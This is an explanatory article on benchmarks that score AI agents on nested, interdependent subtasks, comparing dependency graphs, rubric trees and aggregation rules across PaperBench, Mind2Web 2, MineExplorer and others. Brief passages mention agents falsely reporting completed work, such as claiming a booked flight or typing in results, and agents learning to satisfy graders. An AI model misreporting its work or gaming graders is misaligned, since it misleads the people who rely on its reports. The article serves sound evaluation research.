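# Benchmarks that test AI agents on nested, interdependent subtasks, and how they score completion

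## What is a nested task, and what does it mean to complete one?

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools, for example to run a command, open a web page or edit a spreadsheet, and reads the results to choose its next step. Older benchmarks mostly reported how many tasks an agent finished. Many newer ones divide each long task into smaller parts, check each part and combine the results into a single score. A task is nested when its parts have parts of their own, and interdependent when an agent cannot do some parts properly until it has finished others.

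### Agents, subtasks and checks

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model can see at a given moment) and ends the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and the model working together. The choice of harness can greatly affect performance. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one model, DeepSeek-Flash, inside five agent systems on the same 48 business and software tasks. The weakest system achieved about 6% of a task's goals on average, and the strongest about 24%.

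A subtask, also called a subgoal, checkpoint or requirement, is a part of a task with its own completion check, which tests whether that part is done. The check may be a few lines of code that inspect a file or database, or a question put to a second language model. An agent's own report is weak evidence because the agent can say it has booked a flight when it has not. Anthropic defines the outcome in that case as whether a reservation exists in the database.

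A task or subtask that has its own subtasks is a parent, and those subtasks are its children. A leaf has no children, so the completion check applies to it directly. Hierarchical task networks, a planning method covered in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026), used this scheme before language models existed. A planner splits compound tasks into simpler ones until only primitive tasks remain, which the robot can carry out directly. For instance, it splits moving a ball into finding it, picking it up and placing it.

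### Being part of a task and needing another subtask

The subtasks of a nested task are related in two ways that people often confuse. Each subtask belongs to a parent task, and these parent-child relations form a tree. A subtask may also need the correct result of another subtask, called its prerequisite. These dependencies form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the subtasks that need it.

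One of the *MAC-Bench* tasks concerns housing for 48 households. Each household needs an eligible flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect the keys and a handover pack. The tree shows that all of these belong to the housing task. Changing a household's flat can also change its fee, where it collects its keys and which officer it meets there. These dependencies appear in the dependency graph but not in the tree.

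Chen and colleagues first build a tree by dividing a task repeatedly until each leaf has an outcome that someone could identify. For every subtask, they record the objective, inputs, outputs and shared resources that it reads or changes. They then compare the leaves and draw an arrow from leaf *t* to leaf *t′* if *t* supplies an output or sets up a condition that *t′* requires. The arrows never form a loop, since two subtasks that each depended on the other could not start. They also mark a coupling between two leaves that change the same resource, such as a shared calendar. A coupling has no direction and sets no order.

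This confusion appears in the literature. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) has a diagram of a "dependency tree" in which tasks 2a and 2b each depend on task 1, and task 3 depends on both 2a and 2b. The diagram shows a graph but not a tree, because task 3 has two parents and a node in a tree has at most one. The label probably does no harm in that system, which only needs to determine what to run next. It would cause problems in scoring, because scores usually pass up the tree from the leaves to the whole task, while the effects of a mistake spread from a task to those that depend on it.

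According to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), the links in a task graph can represent precedence, data or logical relations. A precedence link only sets the order of two subtasks, while a data link passes a result from one to the next and can therefore pass on an error.

A long task may have little of this structure. Chen and colleagues drew 50 random tasks from each of three widely used benchmarks: GAIA (research questions), SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). Single or mainly serial work made up 98% of the GAIA sample, 98% of the SWE-bench Verified sample and 74% of the Terminal-Bench sample. Serial work also has dependencies, but they form a single chain. They could confirm substantial, interdependent branches in only 22% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The tasks in *MAC-Bench* have between three and ten branches, with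 a median of five.

### Strict success and partial scores

Strict success counts a task only when the agent has met every requirement of the whole. A partial score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives credit for the completed parts of an unfinished task. In the simplest version it is the share of subtasks that pass. If a task has *K* subtasks, and *c* is 1 for each one that passes and 0 for each one that fails, then

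partial score = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *K*

The two measures are closely related. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines an agent's progress as the share of subgoals it achieves, then applies a threshold to decide whether the run succeeded. With a threshold of 1, a run must achieve every subgoal to succeed, so achieving nine out of ten counts the same as achieving none. Other formulas weight the subtasks or give no credit for the rest if certain subtasks fail.

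An agent can pass every subtask without achieving strict success, because a task can also forbid things. Chen and colleagues tested their grader on a task about Jinja, a software library for filling in templates. They took a correct solution and changed some error information that the task said to leave alone. All five goals still passed, so the progress score stayed at 100%, but the grader rejected the altered solution.

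### Why benchmarks added partial credit in 2024

In early 2024, most language models failed nearly every hard agent task, so almost all of them scored near zero when only full completion counted. Two benchmarks from that year were designed to show how models performed within the tasks they failed.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, assembled nine kinds of task in 1,013 environments, including household chores in a text world, games, web shopping and spreadsheet work. Where a program could compare the current state with the goal directly, as with the cells of a spreadsheet, they used the similarity between the two as the measure of progress. For the other tasks they wrote subgoals by hand. The task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink, put it in the microwave. With *K* subgoals, the progress rate after step *t*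 is

*r*(*t*) = the highest value, over all steps *i* up to *t*, of [*f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*₁) + … + *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)] / *K*

where *f* is 1 if the state *s*ᵢ matches the subgoal and 0 if it does not. Opening the fridge lifts the rate from 0 to 0.25. Since the formula keeps the highest value so far, the rate can never fall, even if the agent later undoes its own work.

Progress rate separated models that had similar success rates. Llama2-13b finished 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b finished 3.9%, a difference too small to mean much, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but finished fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to leave out the closing "finish" action in tasks with tools. How much that omission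 matters depends on what the agent is used for.

To test whether the progress rate was meaningful, four people rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic score. Their ratings correlated with the progress rates above 0.95 on every task. That is very high, but the raters had helped write the paper and knew how they had divided the tasks. They had also edited about 5% of the problems so that only one sequence of subgoals led to each goal, which is rarely the case in real work.

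*TDAG* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to partial credit. It presents an agent system that splits a task into subtasks and revises the remaining ones as results come in. To evaluate the system, it introduces ItineraryBench, a set of 364 travel-planning problems, and a simulator that carries out each itinerary and awards up to 100 points across three levels. The first level checks whether the trip is possible, for example whether a train leaves at the planned time, and awards 60 points multiplied by the share of items that pass. The second awards up to 20 points for meeting constraints such as the budget and opening hours, and the third up to 20 for saving time and money. The scoring rule itself contains a dependency, because the simulator moves up a level only after full marks on the one below. A plan with nine feasible items out of ten therefore earns 54 points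 and gets no credit for keeping to the budget.

Wang and colleagues scored the same runs both by points and as pass or fail, where a pass meant full marks for feasibility. On the hard tasks, the methods had nearly the same pass-or-fail scores but different point scores. They also argued more generally that if only complete success counts, an ability that grows gradually can seem to appear all at once.

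The TDAG paper calls it cascading task failure when a failed intermediate subtask makes the whole task fail. Across five methods, about 35% of these failures came from a method that fixed its plan at the start, and about 4% came from TDAG. The paper attributes the failures to rigid plans, but a single agent with no fixed plan accounted for another 33%, so rigidity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

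The models in both studies are long out of date, but the studies' reasoning has held up. The first version of OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, scored tasks as pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, and its graders check them all against the computer's final state, in no fixed order. An agent that completes a step and later undoes it would therefore lose credit for that step, whereas it would keep the credit in *AgentBoard*. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) adds that crediting intermediate steps is useful for training because it gives a model feedback before a long run ends.

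A bare "fail" can hide how much of a task an agent completed. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three runs of the same spreadsheet task that all failed the official test. Judging by the logs, the runs had met three, five and nine of the task's nine requirements. Qin, Yin and Wang counted the official verdict as a tenth item, which gave scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. They warn that a high partial score can hide one fatal violation among many satisfied items, so they also report a strict measure.

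Average progress and the number of completed tasks can rank systems differently. In *MAC-Bench*'s tests with DeepSeek-Flash, a team of agents called Meta-Team averaged 23.88% progress and a single agent averaged 21.88%, but the team finished two tasks and the single agent finished three. Each task was run only once, so a difference of one task doesn't show which system is better. Readers still need to know which measure a ranking uses.

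### A worked example: the sales report

Suppose a company asks an agent for a sales report covering four regions. The task has three subtasks (Data, Analysis and Report), which contain seven leaves, or subtasks that aren't divided further.

| Leaf | Parent | What the agent has to do | Prerequisites | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Data | Download the sales file | none | passes |
| d2 | Data | Remove duplicate rows | d1 | fails |
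| a1 | Analysis | Calculate the total for region 1 | d2 | passes |
| a2 | Analysis | Calculate the total for region 2 | d2 | passes |
| a3 | Analysis | Calculate the total for region 3 | d2 | passes |
| a4 | Analysis | Calculate the total for region 4 | d2 | passes |
| r1 | Report | State the correct conclusion | a1, a2, a3, a4 | fails |

The "Parent" column defines the tree, and the "Prerequisites" column defines the dependency graph. The graph has nine arrows: one from d1 to d2, four from d2 to the regional totals, and four from the totals to r1. All except the arrow from d1 to d2 connect subtasks under different parents, so the tree alone does not show that all of Analysis depends on d2.

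In the run, the agent downloads the right file but fails to remove the duplicates. An arrow in a dependency graph means that a subtask needs a correct result, but a spreadsheet will still add up duplicate rows, so the agent can carry on. It applies the right formula to each region. The checks on a1 to a4 test whether each formula is right for the data it received, so all four pass, even though the totals count some sales twice. The agent then draws the wrong conclusion from those totals.

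A designer could have written stricter checks that compared each total with the true figure, and then a1 to a4 could have failed too. Both kinds of check are defensible, since the original checks test whether the agent can calculate a total and the stricter ones test whether the company has a total it can use.

Real runs go wrong in much the same way. In a *MAC-Bench* task about a market, agents allocated pitches to traders and arranged 48 inspections. Chen and colleagues found that the allocations were consistent with one another, as were the inspections, but 39 of the inspections did not match the allocations they were supposed to follow.

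## How do benchmarks build tasks from parent and child subtasks?

Designers build nested tasks in three main ways. Experts can divide a real piece of work into parts. A program or a team of agents can join small tasks into larger ones. Designers can also lengthen one task in controlled steps and measure how success changes. Dividing real work keeps the task realistic but takes weeks of expert time. Composed and lengthened tasks take less expert time and are easier to control, but they may not resemble anything people need done.

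### PaperBench: experts divide a real task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, the agent receives the text and some clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code, and supply a script that reruns the experiments. The graders run that script on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

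Each paper has a rubric tree, a grading scheme that divides the goal into requirements level by level. The root requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions, and its children cover the individual contributions. Lower nodes are specific outcomes, such as fine-tuning a particular model with the settings in the paper's appendix. The designers kept dividing until they judged that an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves and about 2,900 parent nodes in total, and individual trees range from 94 to 2,551 nodes. A larger tree does not necessarily mean a more difficult paper, because a paper that tests one method under many conditions can need a leaf for each condition.

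The leaves are of three types. The examples here concern a method for forecasting what a language model will forget:

- A Code Development leaf asks whether the code appears to implement something correctly, such as generating a model's predictions on the test data.
- An Execution leaf asks whether the script ran a step, such as evaluating the forecasting method and recording its scores.
- A Result Match leaf asks whether the output supports the paper's finding, such as that removing one component of the method lowers its scores.

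Result Match leaves alone would be enough to judge replication, because replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other leaf types so that an agent earns some credit for writing good code even if it never gets the code to run.

PaperBench's leaf types imply an order, because code has to exist before it can run and has to run before it can produce a result. The tree does not record that order, and only one blanket rule reflects it: a submission without the script scores zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf. A language model grades each leaf separately, and the scores pass up the tree using weights that the designers chose for importance, not difficulty. Because there is no dependency graph, an agent that loads the wrong dataset could fail dozens of leaves without the rubric showing that they share a cause.

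The main strength of this method is realism. The papers are published research, and one of each paper's authors helped write its rubric. But the method is slow and expensive. Each rubric took several weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them well. Running OpenAI's o1 model for 12 hours on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for grading. The method also gives designers little control over difficulty. Because the papers differ in topic, computing needs and number of steps, a low score does not show whether length or dependencies caused it.

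Machine-written rubrics could save much of the work of writing them by hand. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) uses automatically generated rubrics to grade replications and reports that the grades agree with human assessments. An agent trained on these grades outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks kept out of its training. These results are promising, but agreement on a replication's overall quality does not show that the machine divided the paper as its author would have. The trained agent may also have learned some of what this kind of rubric rewards.

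### Where PaperBench results stand

The best agent in the main 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. With a different harness, o1 reached 24.4%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the recruits' best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. In a longer comparison, o1 led at first but gained little after its first hour, and the recruits overtook it after 24 hours.

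These scores are now out of date, but newer ones are not always comparable because many agent systems report results on PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version that grades only the Code Development leaves and never runs the code. On this version, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. *DeepRepro* (2026) reports an average of 75.09 across all 20 papers, and *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7 using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer models can probably do better.

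These scores should be compared with 43.4%, not 21.0%. Published tables may mix the two versions of the benchmark. *ReproAgent* lists older scores of 19.8 and 16.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to its 21.0 and 16.1 on the full benchmark. If the listed scores are from the full benchmark, part of the apparent improvement comes from dropping the harder leaves. Code-Dev scores are also a weak guide to full replication scores, with a correlation of only 0.48 for o1.

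A newer benchmark, PaperBenchX, suggests that complete replication is still difficult. According to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the company UniPat AI built the benchmark from 93 research papers, and the strongest model it tested, GPT-6 Astra, fully replicated 13 of them (13.98%). This figure does not contradict the Code-Dev scores, because it comes from different papers and counts only full replications, whereas Code-Dev gives partial credit.

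### MineExplorer: a team of agents composes tasks

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MineExplorer*, compose tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build things. They began with 3,382 small tasks and had a language model remove those that depend on peculiar rules of the game, which left 1,497. A team of five agents then turns small tasks into larger ones:

1. The task selector receives ten random small tasks and picks between one and four that fit together. It draws their dependency graph and writes the instruction.
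2. The scene designer builds the surroundings and inspects them from inside the game.
3. The milestone agent writes a check for each subtask, for example whether the player now holds a certain item.
4. The Minecraft expert looks for steps that rely on obscure game rules.
5. The validator confirms that the graph has no loops and that every check matches its subtask.

The agents revise the task until the graph, scene and checks pass validation. By design, the selector leaves some prerequisites out of the instruction. For example, the instruction might be to mine a block, with no mention of the tool the player needs to make first. Walking to something already in view does not count as a hidden prerequisite.

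Composing tasks this way is quick, but many of the resulting tasks are faulty. Human reviewers accepted 78% of the team's 1,039 tasks, compared with 44% of a single agent's. They accepted 89% of the team's one-subtask tasks but only 66% of those with four. Ju and colleagues kept only the 813 accepted tasks. The reviewers checked that each graph was well formed, but such a graph can still contain an arrow that the game does not require, for instance if there is another way to reach the goal.

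Ju and colleagues also calculate a difficulty score from the graph. They list which of 14 abilities each subtask needs, such as recognizing objects, reasoning about causes or crafting. For a subtask *j* and an ability *c*, let *n*(*c*, *j*) be the number of subtasks that need *c*, counting *j* itself and everything it depends on. If the task has *V* subtasks and there are *C* abilities, then

*d* = √( [sum of *n*(*c*, *j*)² over all *c* and *j*] / (*V* × *C*) )

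Two subtasks that each need the same seven abilities have a difficulty score of 0.71 if neither depends on the other, the same as one of them alone. If one is a prerequisite of the other, the score rises to 1.12. The score depends on how the subtasks are linked, not just how many there are. For most models, success fell by around 50% between the easiest and hardest tasks on this scale.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results. It reached the final goal in 78% of tasks with one subtask, 33% with two, 21% with three and 12% with four. The share of individual checks it passed fell only slightly, from 57% with two subtasks to 53% with four.

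The hidden prerequisites may not fully explain the fall in completed tasks, because longer tasks also involve more movement, and checks failed most often because the agent could not find its way. The same Claude model also helped build the tasks, and the reviewers judged them by watching its runs. Ju and colleagues argue that rule-based checks and human review limit any resulting bias. That seems reasonable for the scoring, but it is less clear that these measures remove bias from the choice of tasks.

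### MobileWeave: a program links the subtasks

MineExplorer uses language models to identify which subtasks depend on each other. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each task as a small program before describing it in words. The method was designed to train agents that operate phone apps, but every task has a completion check, so it would also work for testing.

They start from the code of simulated apps. A language model extracts what each function needs and what it returns, and labels each value by its meaning. A phone number and the body of a note are both text, for example, but the labels stop the program from using one as the other. Templates then combine between two and four single-goal programs using three kinds of link:

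- A value link passes information on, such as a meeting's remarks that become the body of a note.
- An object link directs a later step to something an earlier step found or made, such as pinning the note the agent has just created.
- A state link requires a change before a question whose answer depends on it, such as switching the unit for wind speed before reading it.

The system runs the program directly through the apps' functions to confirm that the task is possible. A language model then judges whether a person might plausibly ask for it and writes the instruction. The instruction and the completion check come from the same program, so an agent that copies the wrong meeting's remarks into the note fails even though it created a note. Of the 1,376 composite tasks, 195 have no links and ask for two separate things.

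This gives strong assurance that the links between subtasks are real, but less assurance that the tasks are realistic. It is hard to see why anyone would want one of the tasks that passed the plausibility review, in which the agent reads the school year on a student rail discount and enters it as the note on a bill in a payment app.

He and colleagues also tested whether links between subtasks make tasks harder. They trained a small model on single-goal tasks, then found 253 composite tasks in which it could complete each part in at least six of eight attempts. It succeeded in 71.3% of its attempts at the composites, so ability on the parts usually carried over. But on 42 of them, it succeeded in at most two of eight attempts, averaging 9.2%. Some of this gap may come from occasional failures on the parts. A model that completes each of three unlinked parts 75% of the time would complete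 all three only 42% of the time.

A more informative comparison came from further training one copy of the model on 200 linked tasks and another on versions of the same tasks with the links removed. For example, instead of copying a meeting's remarks into a note, the second copy reported the remarks and separately wrote a note about buying milk. Success on the 42 hard tasks rose to 60.1% with linked training and 40.8% with unlinked training. Because He and colleagues chose these tasks for their low scores, some of the gain may reflect initial scores that were low by chance. That would affect both copies about equally, so the 19-point difference is good evidence that carrying results from one subtask to another is a separate skill.

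The error counts show the same pattern. Both kinds of training cut the number of runs that skipped a subtask from 60 to about 12. Runs that finished one subtask but never reached the next fell from 126 to 69 with linked training and to 86 with unlinked training. A benchmark could use the same matched pairs as test tasks to measure how much linking subtasks lowers an agent's performance when the number of subtasks is fixed.

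### HORIZON: designers lengthen a task in steps

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON to find out how long a task can become before agents start to fail. They measure a task's length by *H*\*, the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, including a search, a price filter and the checkout. An inefficient agent might take 50 actions, but the task's length would still be eight.

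This separates the length of a task from the unnecessary actions an agent takes. *H*\* can come from a program that solves the task, a formal specification or an expert's demonstration. A demonstration is the weakest of these because it shows that a certain number of actions is enough, but doesn't rule out a shorter route.

Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task. At extension level *s*,

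*H*\*(*s*) = *H*\*(base) + Δ(*s*)

where Δ(*s*), the number of added actions, grows with every level. In operating-system tasks, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. In database tasks, it may add two or three filters. An ideal agent cannot skip these steps.

Breadth extension joins *s* separate tasks instead:

*H*\*(*s*) = *H*₁\* + *H*₂\* + … + *H*ₛ\* + ε(*s*)

Here ε(*s*) is the extra work of handling several goals at once. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes and moved on to a sphere may need to check that the cubes are still standing. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider breadth extension better suited to web and robot tasks, where the starting situation varies, and depth extension better suited to operating systems and databases.

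GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted each set of tasks three times in all four areas. As tasks were extended, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply, except in robotics, where it fell steeply from the start. Web agents failed after very little extension, while agents working with operating systems and databases could handle more. After the drop, the two models became harder to tell apart in every area except robotics.

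The sharp drop is a useful finding, but comparing where it happens in different areas is risky. The separate tasks in a breadth extension are not prerequisites of one another, so those results mostly reflect how well an agent keeps track of several goals. A depth extension instead adds steps the agent must complete to reach one goal. The areas where agents failed early are also the ones suited to breadth extension, so it is hard to separate the effect of the area from the effect of the method. The levels don't match either, since level three means three joined tasks in a breadth extension and two rounds of added steps in a depth extension.

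*H*\* also doesn't fully separate length from difficulty, because it counts every action equally, although a permission check may be harder than the command it protects. To keep the type of task constant, Wang, Bai and colleagues include all the tasks from one level in the next and add longer ones. If they average success over the whole set, the shorter tasks will raise the average and hide part of the drop in success on the longest tasks.

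They also had a language model sort the causes of failure into seven categories. It attributed 72.5% of failures to problems during the run, such as misread instructions, poor plans and accumulated mistakes, and the other 27.5% to memory limits, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. In one example of an accumulated mistake, similar to the sales report, an agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, so every later calculation that uses the table is too high.

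### What changes when the agent can see the division?

An agent can receive the whole division of a task, part of it or none. The benchmarks that divide or compose tasks make different choices:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | The paper and the authors' clarifications | Every requirement, and which ones matter most |
| MineExplorer | An instruction that omits some prerequisites | The missing prerequisites and their order |
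| MobileWeave | The goals and where each value comes from | The values themselves, and how to carry them over |

Starace and colleagues hide the rubric so that agents cannot work towards the grading criteria instead of the paper. This makes planning part of the test. An agent that saw the rubric could treat its leaves as a to-do list, and its score would reflect coding ability more than judgement about what to replicate. But without the rubric, an agent might fail a leaf after a reasonable reading of an ambiguous paper. The authors' clarifications reduce that risk, partly by listing experiments the agent can leave out.

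Showing agents the prerequisites in MineExplorer would remove much of what the benchmark is meant to test, but it would also help explain their failures. If agents still failed with the full list, the main obstacle would be navigation or some other practical skill.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of dividing a task is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the division. One PaperBench experiment comes fairly close. Starace and colleagues changed the harness so that it prompted agents to work piece by piece and stopped them from finishing early. The score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. This suggests that the same guidance can help one model and hinder another, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of showing agents the subtasks, because the agents still had no access to the rubric and the harness changed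 two things at once.

The agent's own planning made a smaller difference in *DeepRepro*. On five papers, a mode with more detailed planning raised the average Code-Dev score from 82.07 to 84.22 but took about an hour and a half instead of an hour. An agent's plan can leave out requirements the agent would have missed anyway, while a list from the designers would include them.

In the sales report example, when the company asks only for a report, the agent has to notice the duplicate rows itself. If the instruction lists removing them as a step, the same check only tests whether the agent can remove duplicates it has been told about.

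## How is a parent task's score calculated from its children?

Once every leaf has a result, the grader applies an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the children's scores into the parent's score. It starts with the lowest parents and works up to the root, whose score is the score of the whole task. Rules differ mainly in how much each child counts and in whether one failure can cancel the credit for everything else. In the sales report example, five of the seven leaves pass, and the run would score anywhere from 0 to 0.78 depending on which benchmark's rule is used. These figures ignore prerequisites, so a leaf that passes its own check counts as passed even if something it depended on failed.

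### All-or-nothing scores and flat averages

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a parent scores 1 if every child scores 1, and 0 otherwise. Applying this rule at every level of the tree is the same as strict success, and the sales report scores 0.

The simplest partial score is a flat average, which is the share of leaves that pass, regardless of where they sit in the tree. In the sales report, 5 of the 7 leaves pass, so the score is 0.71. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, calculates its partial score this way, except for a special rule for failed prerequisites.

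A task in *WebArena-Pro* counts as a success only when this score is 1, which requires every leaf to pass. The other rules in this section also give a score of 1 only when every leaf passes, provided that every leaf has some weight. For a given set of leaves, the choice of rule therefore affects partial scores but not the success rate.

### Averages that follow the tree

The alternative to a flat average is to average the children of each parent separately. If a parent has *k* children with scores *s* and weights *w*, then

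parent's score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

PaperBench uses this formula with weights that its designers chose to reflect each child's importance. With equal weights, the sales report gets 0.5 for Data, 1 for Analysis and 0 for Report, so its overall score is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. This is lower than the flat average because the four regional totals, which all pass, count for one third of the score instead of four sevenths.

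Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use equal weights in RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no checks for AI health assistants. They give the root a weight of 1 and divide it equally among the children at each level. If *c*₁ is the number of children the root has, *c*₂ the number that the next parent on the path has, and so on down to the leaf, then

leaf's weight = 1/*c*₁ × 1/*c*₂ × … × 1/*c*ₖ

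A leaf's weight therefore depends on how many siblings it and each of its ancestors have. In the sales report, d1 and d2 each have a weight of 1/6, each regional total has 1/12, and the conclusion has 1/3. The conclusion counts four times as much as a regional total because it is the only leaf under Report, not because anyone decided it was four times as important.

Zhang and colleagues chose equal division to avoid the bias of setting weights by hand. This removes one decision, but the weights then depend on the shape of the tree, which someone still has to design. If the designer had put the sales report's first six leaves directly under a single parent called Preparation, that parent would score 5/6 and Report would still score 0. The total would fall from 0.50 to 0.42 with no change in what the agent did.

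Flat averages avoid this problem but reward repetition. If the company had 40 regions instead of four, and the agent handled them all the same way, the flat average would rise to 41/43, or 0.95, while the equal-weight tree would still give 0.50. This matters for benchmarks such as PaperBench, where some papers need many similar leaves.

Most health questions involve only a few of the checks in RubricsTree, so a language model first selects the relevant ones. The score is the total weight of the selected checks that pass, divided by the total weight of all the selected checks. The score therefore also depends on which checks the model selects. If a similar system left out the check on the sales report's conclusion, the report's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

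### Subtracting credit for contradictions

The weighted tree in *SLR-EVAL* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers from missing ones, while an average normally counts both as 0. Agents review 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. They list the flaws in each proposal and suggest revisions, and a panel of language models compares their lists with 1,726 points from reviews by the projects' own experts.

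A leaf scores 1 if the agent's review satisfies it, 0 if the review misses it and −1 if the review contradicts it. Each node has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 relative to its siblings. For example, one parent has three leaves with weights of 2, 1 and 3. An agent that satisfies the first and third but misses the second scores

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.833

The penalty is meant to stop agents from earning credit by making many guesses. Suggestions that match none of the experts' points do not change the score, because they may be good ideas that the experts did not think of.

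In the sales report, failing to remove the duplicates is an omission, but stating the wrong conclusion contradicts the correct one. The Report subtask would therefore score −1 instead of 0, and with equal weights the whole task would score (0.5 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.17. This formula allows negative scores, so a score of 0 may come from an agent that did nothing or from one whose positive and negative scores added up to zero.

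The penalty lowered Grok 4.6's score at high reasoning effort from 0.304 to 0.223. It also affects comparisons between effort settings. With the penalty, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored slightly lower at higher effort. Without it, Astra's and Gemini's scores stayed flat and Grok's fell by only half as much. At least for Astra and Gemini, higher effort came with more contradictions but not many fewer good points. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had the highest score in the test, 0.447 with the penalty included.

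### Mind2Web 2 and the gate-then-average rule

Any average lets success on one part of a task make up for failure on another, which is a poor fit for some requirements. With equal weights, a shopping list that meets four of five requirements but goes over budget would score 80%, even if the shopper can't afford it.

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule that allows partial credit for some requirements but not others. The benchmark has 130 tasks in which an agent searches the live web, combines what it finds and writes an answer with links to its sources. The tasks and grading scripts took more than 1,000 hours of work. Each task has its own rubric tree, with an average of 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves. The largest tree has 603 nodes, and the deepest have six levels.

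The designers mark each node as critical or non-critical. A critical requirement is one whose failure sets its parent's score to zero. The parent's score is then

- 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- the average of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there is at least one non-critical child;
- 1, if all the children are critical and all of them score 1.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the five pieces are non-critical, so an agent that finds four suitable pieces within the budget scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it goes over budget, it scores 0. Every requirement for each piece is also critical, so a wardrobe that fails just one scores 0.

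A critical requirement that passes allows the other children to count but is itself left out of the average. Marking a requirement as critical can therefore lower the parent's score but never raise it. If the requirement fails, the parent scores 0. If it passes, its score of 1 is removed from the average, which cannot increase the average because no child scores above 1.

Some parent tasks are also sequential, which means their children are ordered and an agent that fails one gets no credit for any later ones. For example, if a task asks for a certain paper and then for its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

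Gou and colleagues allow partial credit only when an incomplete result represents real progress that is of some use to the person who asked for it. They decided that an item meeting only some of its criteria usually doesn't qualify, so it earns nothing. They also made source links critical wherever it was reasonable to expect them, so the score depends on accurate citation as well as good searching. For example, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, often reached the right page but gave the wrong address for it in its answer, which counts as a failure to find the item.

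### How agents scored on Mind2Web 2

Gou and colleagues tested ten systems between April and June 2025. OpenAI Deep Research did best, with an average partial score of 0.54, and fully completed 28% of tasks. People who attempted 30 of the tasks averaged 0.79 and fully completed 54%, but they took about 18 minutes per task, compared with about eight for Deep Research. Three weaker systems, ChatGPT Search, Operator and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, all had a partial score of 0.26 but fully completed 6%, 10% and 11% of tasks, respectively. The same average partial score can therefore come from a few complete answers or many incomplete ones.

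Newer systems have passed the 2025 result. *QUEST* (2026) reports 30.7% for its own open-weight 35-billion-parameter model, against 28.0% for OpenAI Deep Research. The scores are not fully comparable, because Gou and colleagues revised several tasks in October 2025. They also released the test set's grading scripts, which they had kept private so that developers could not train agents to satisfy them. Later scores may partly reflect that release.

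### PPT-Eval's softer penalty

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found the gate too harsh for the tasks in *PPT-EVAL*, which tests agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as sorting a table or replacing a diagram. One task was to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. The agent added the circle for it but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related chart. Gate-then-average would give this attempt 0, although the agent had done part of the work.

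They kept the division into critical and non-critical requirements but changed the formula. If a parent has children of both kinds,

parent's score = the larger of 0 and [*C* − *λ*(1 − *N*)]

where *C* is the average score of the critical children, *N* is the average score of the non-critical children, and *λ* is 0.3. If all the children are of the same kind, the parent's score is their plain average. A failed critical requirement now lowers the score in proportion, and failures on non-critical requirements can take away at most 0.3.

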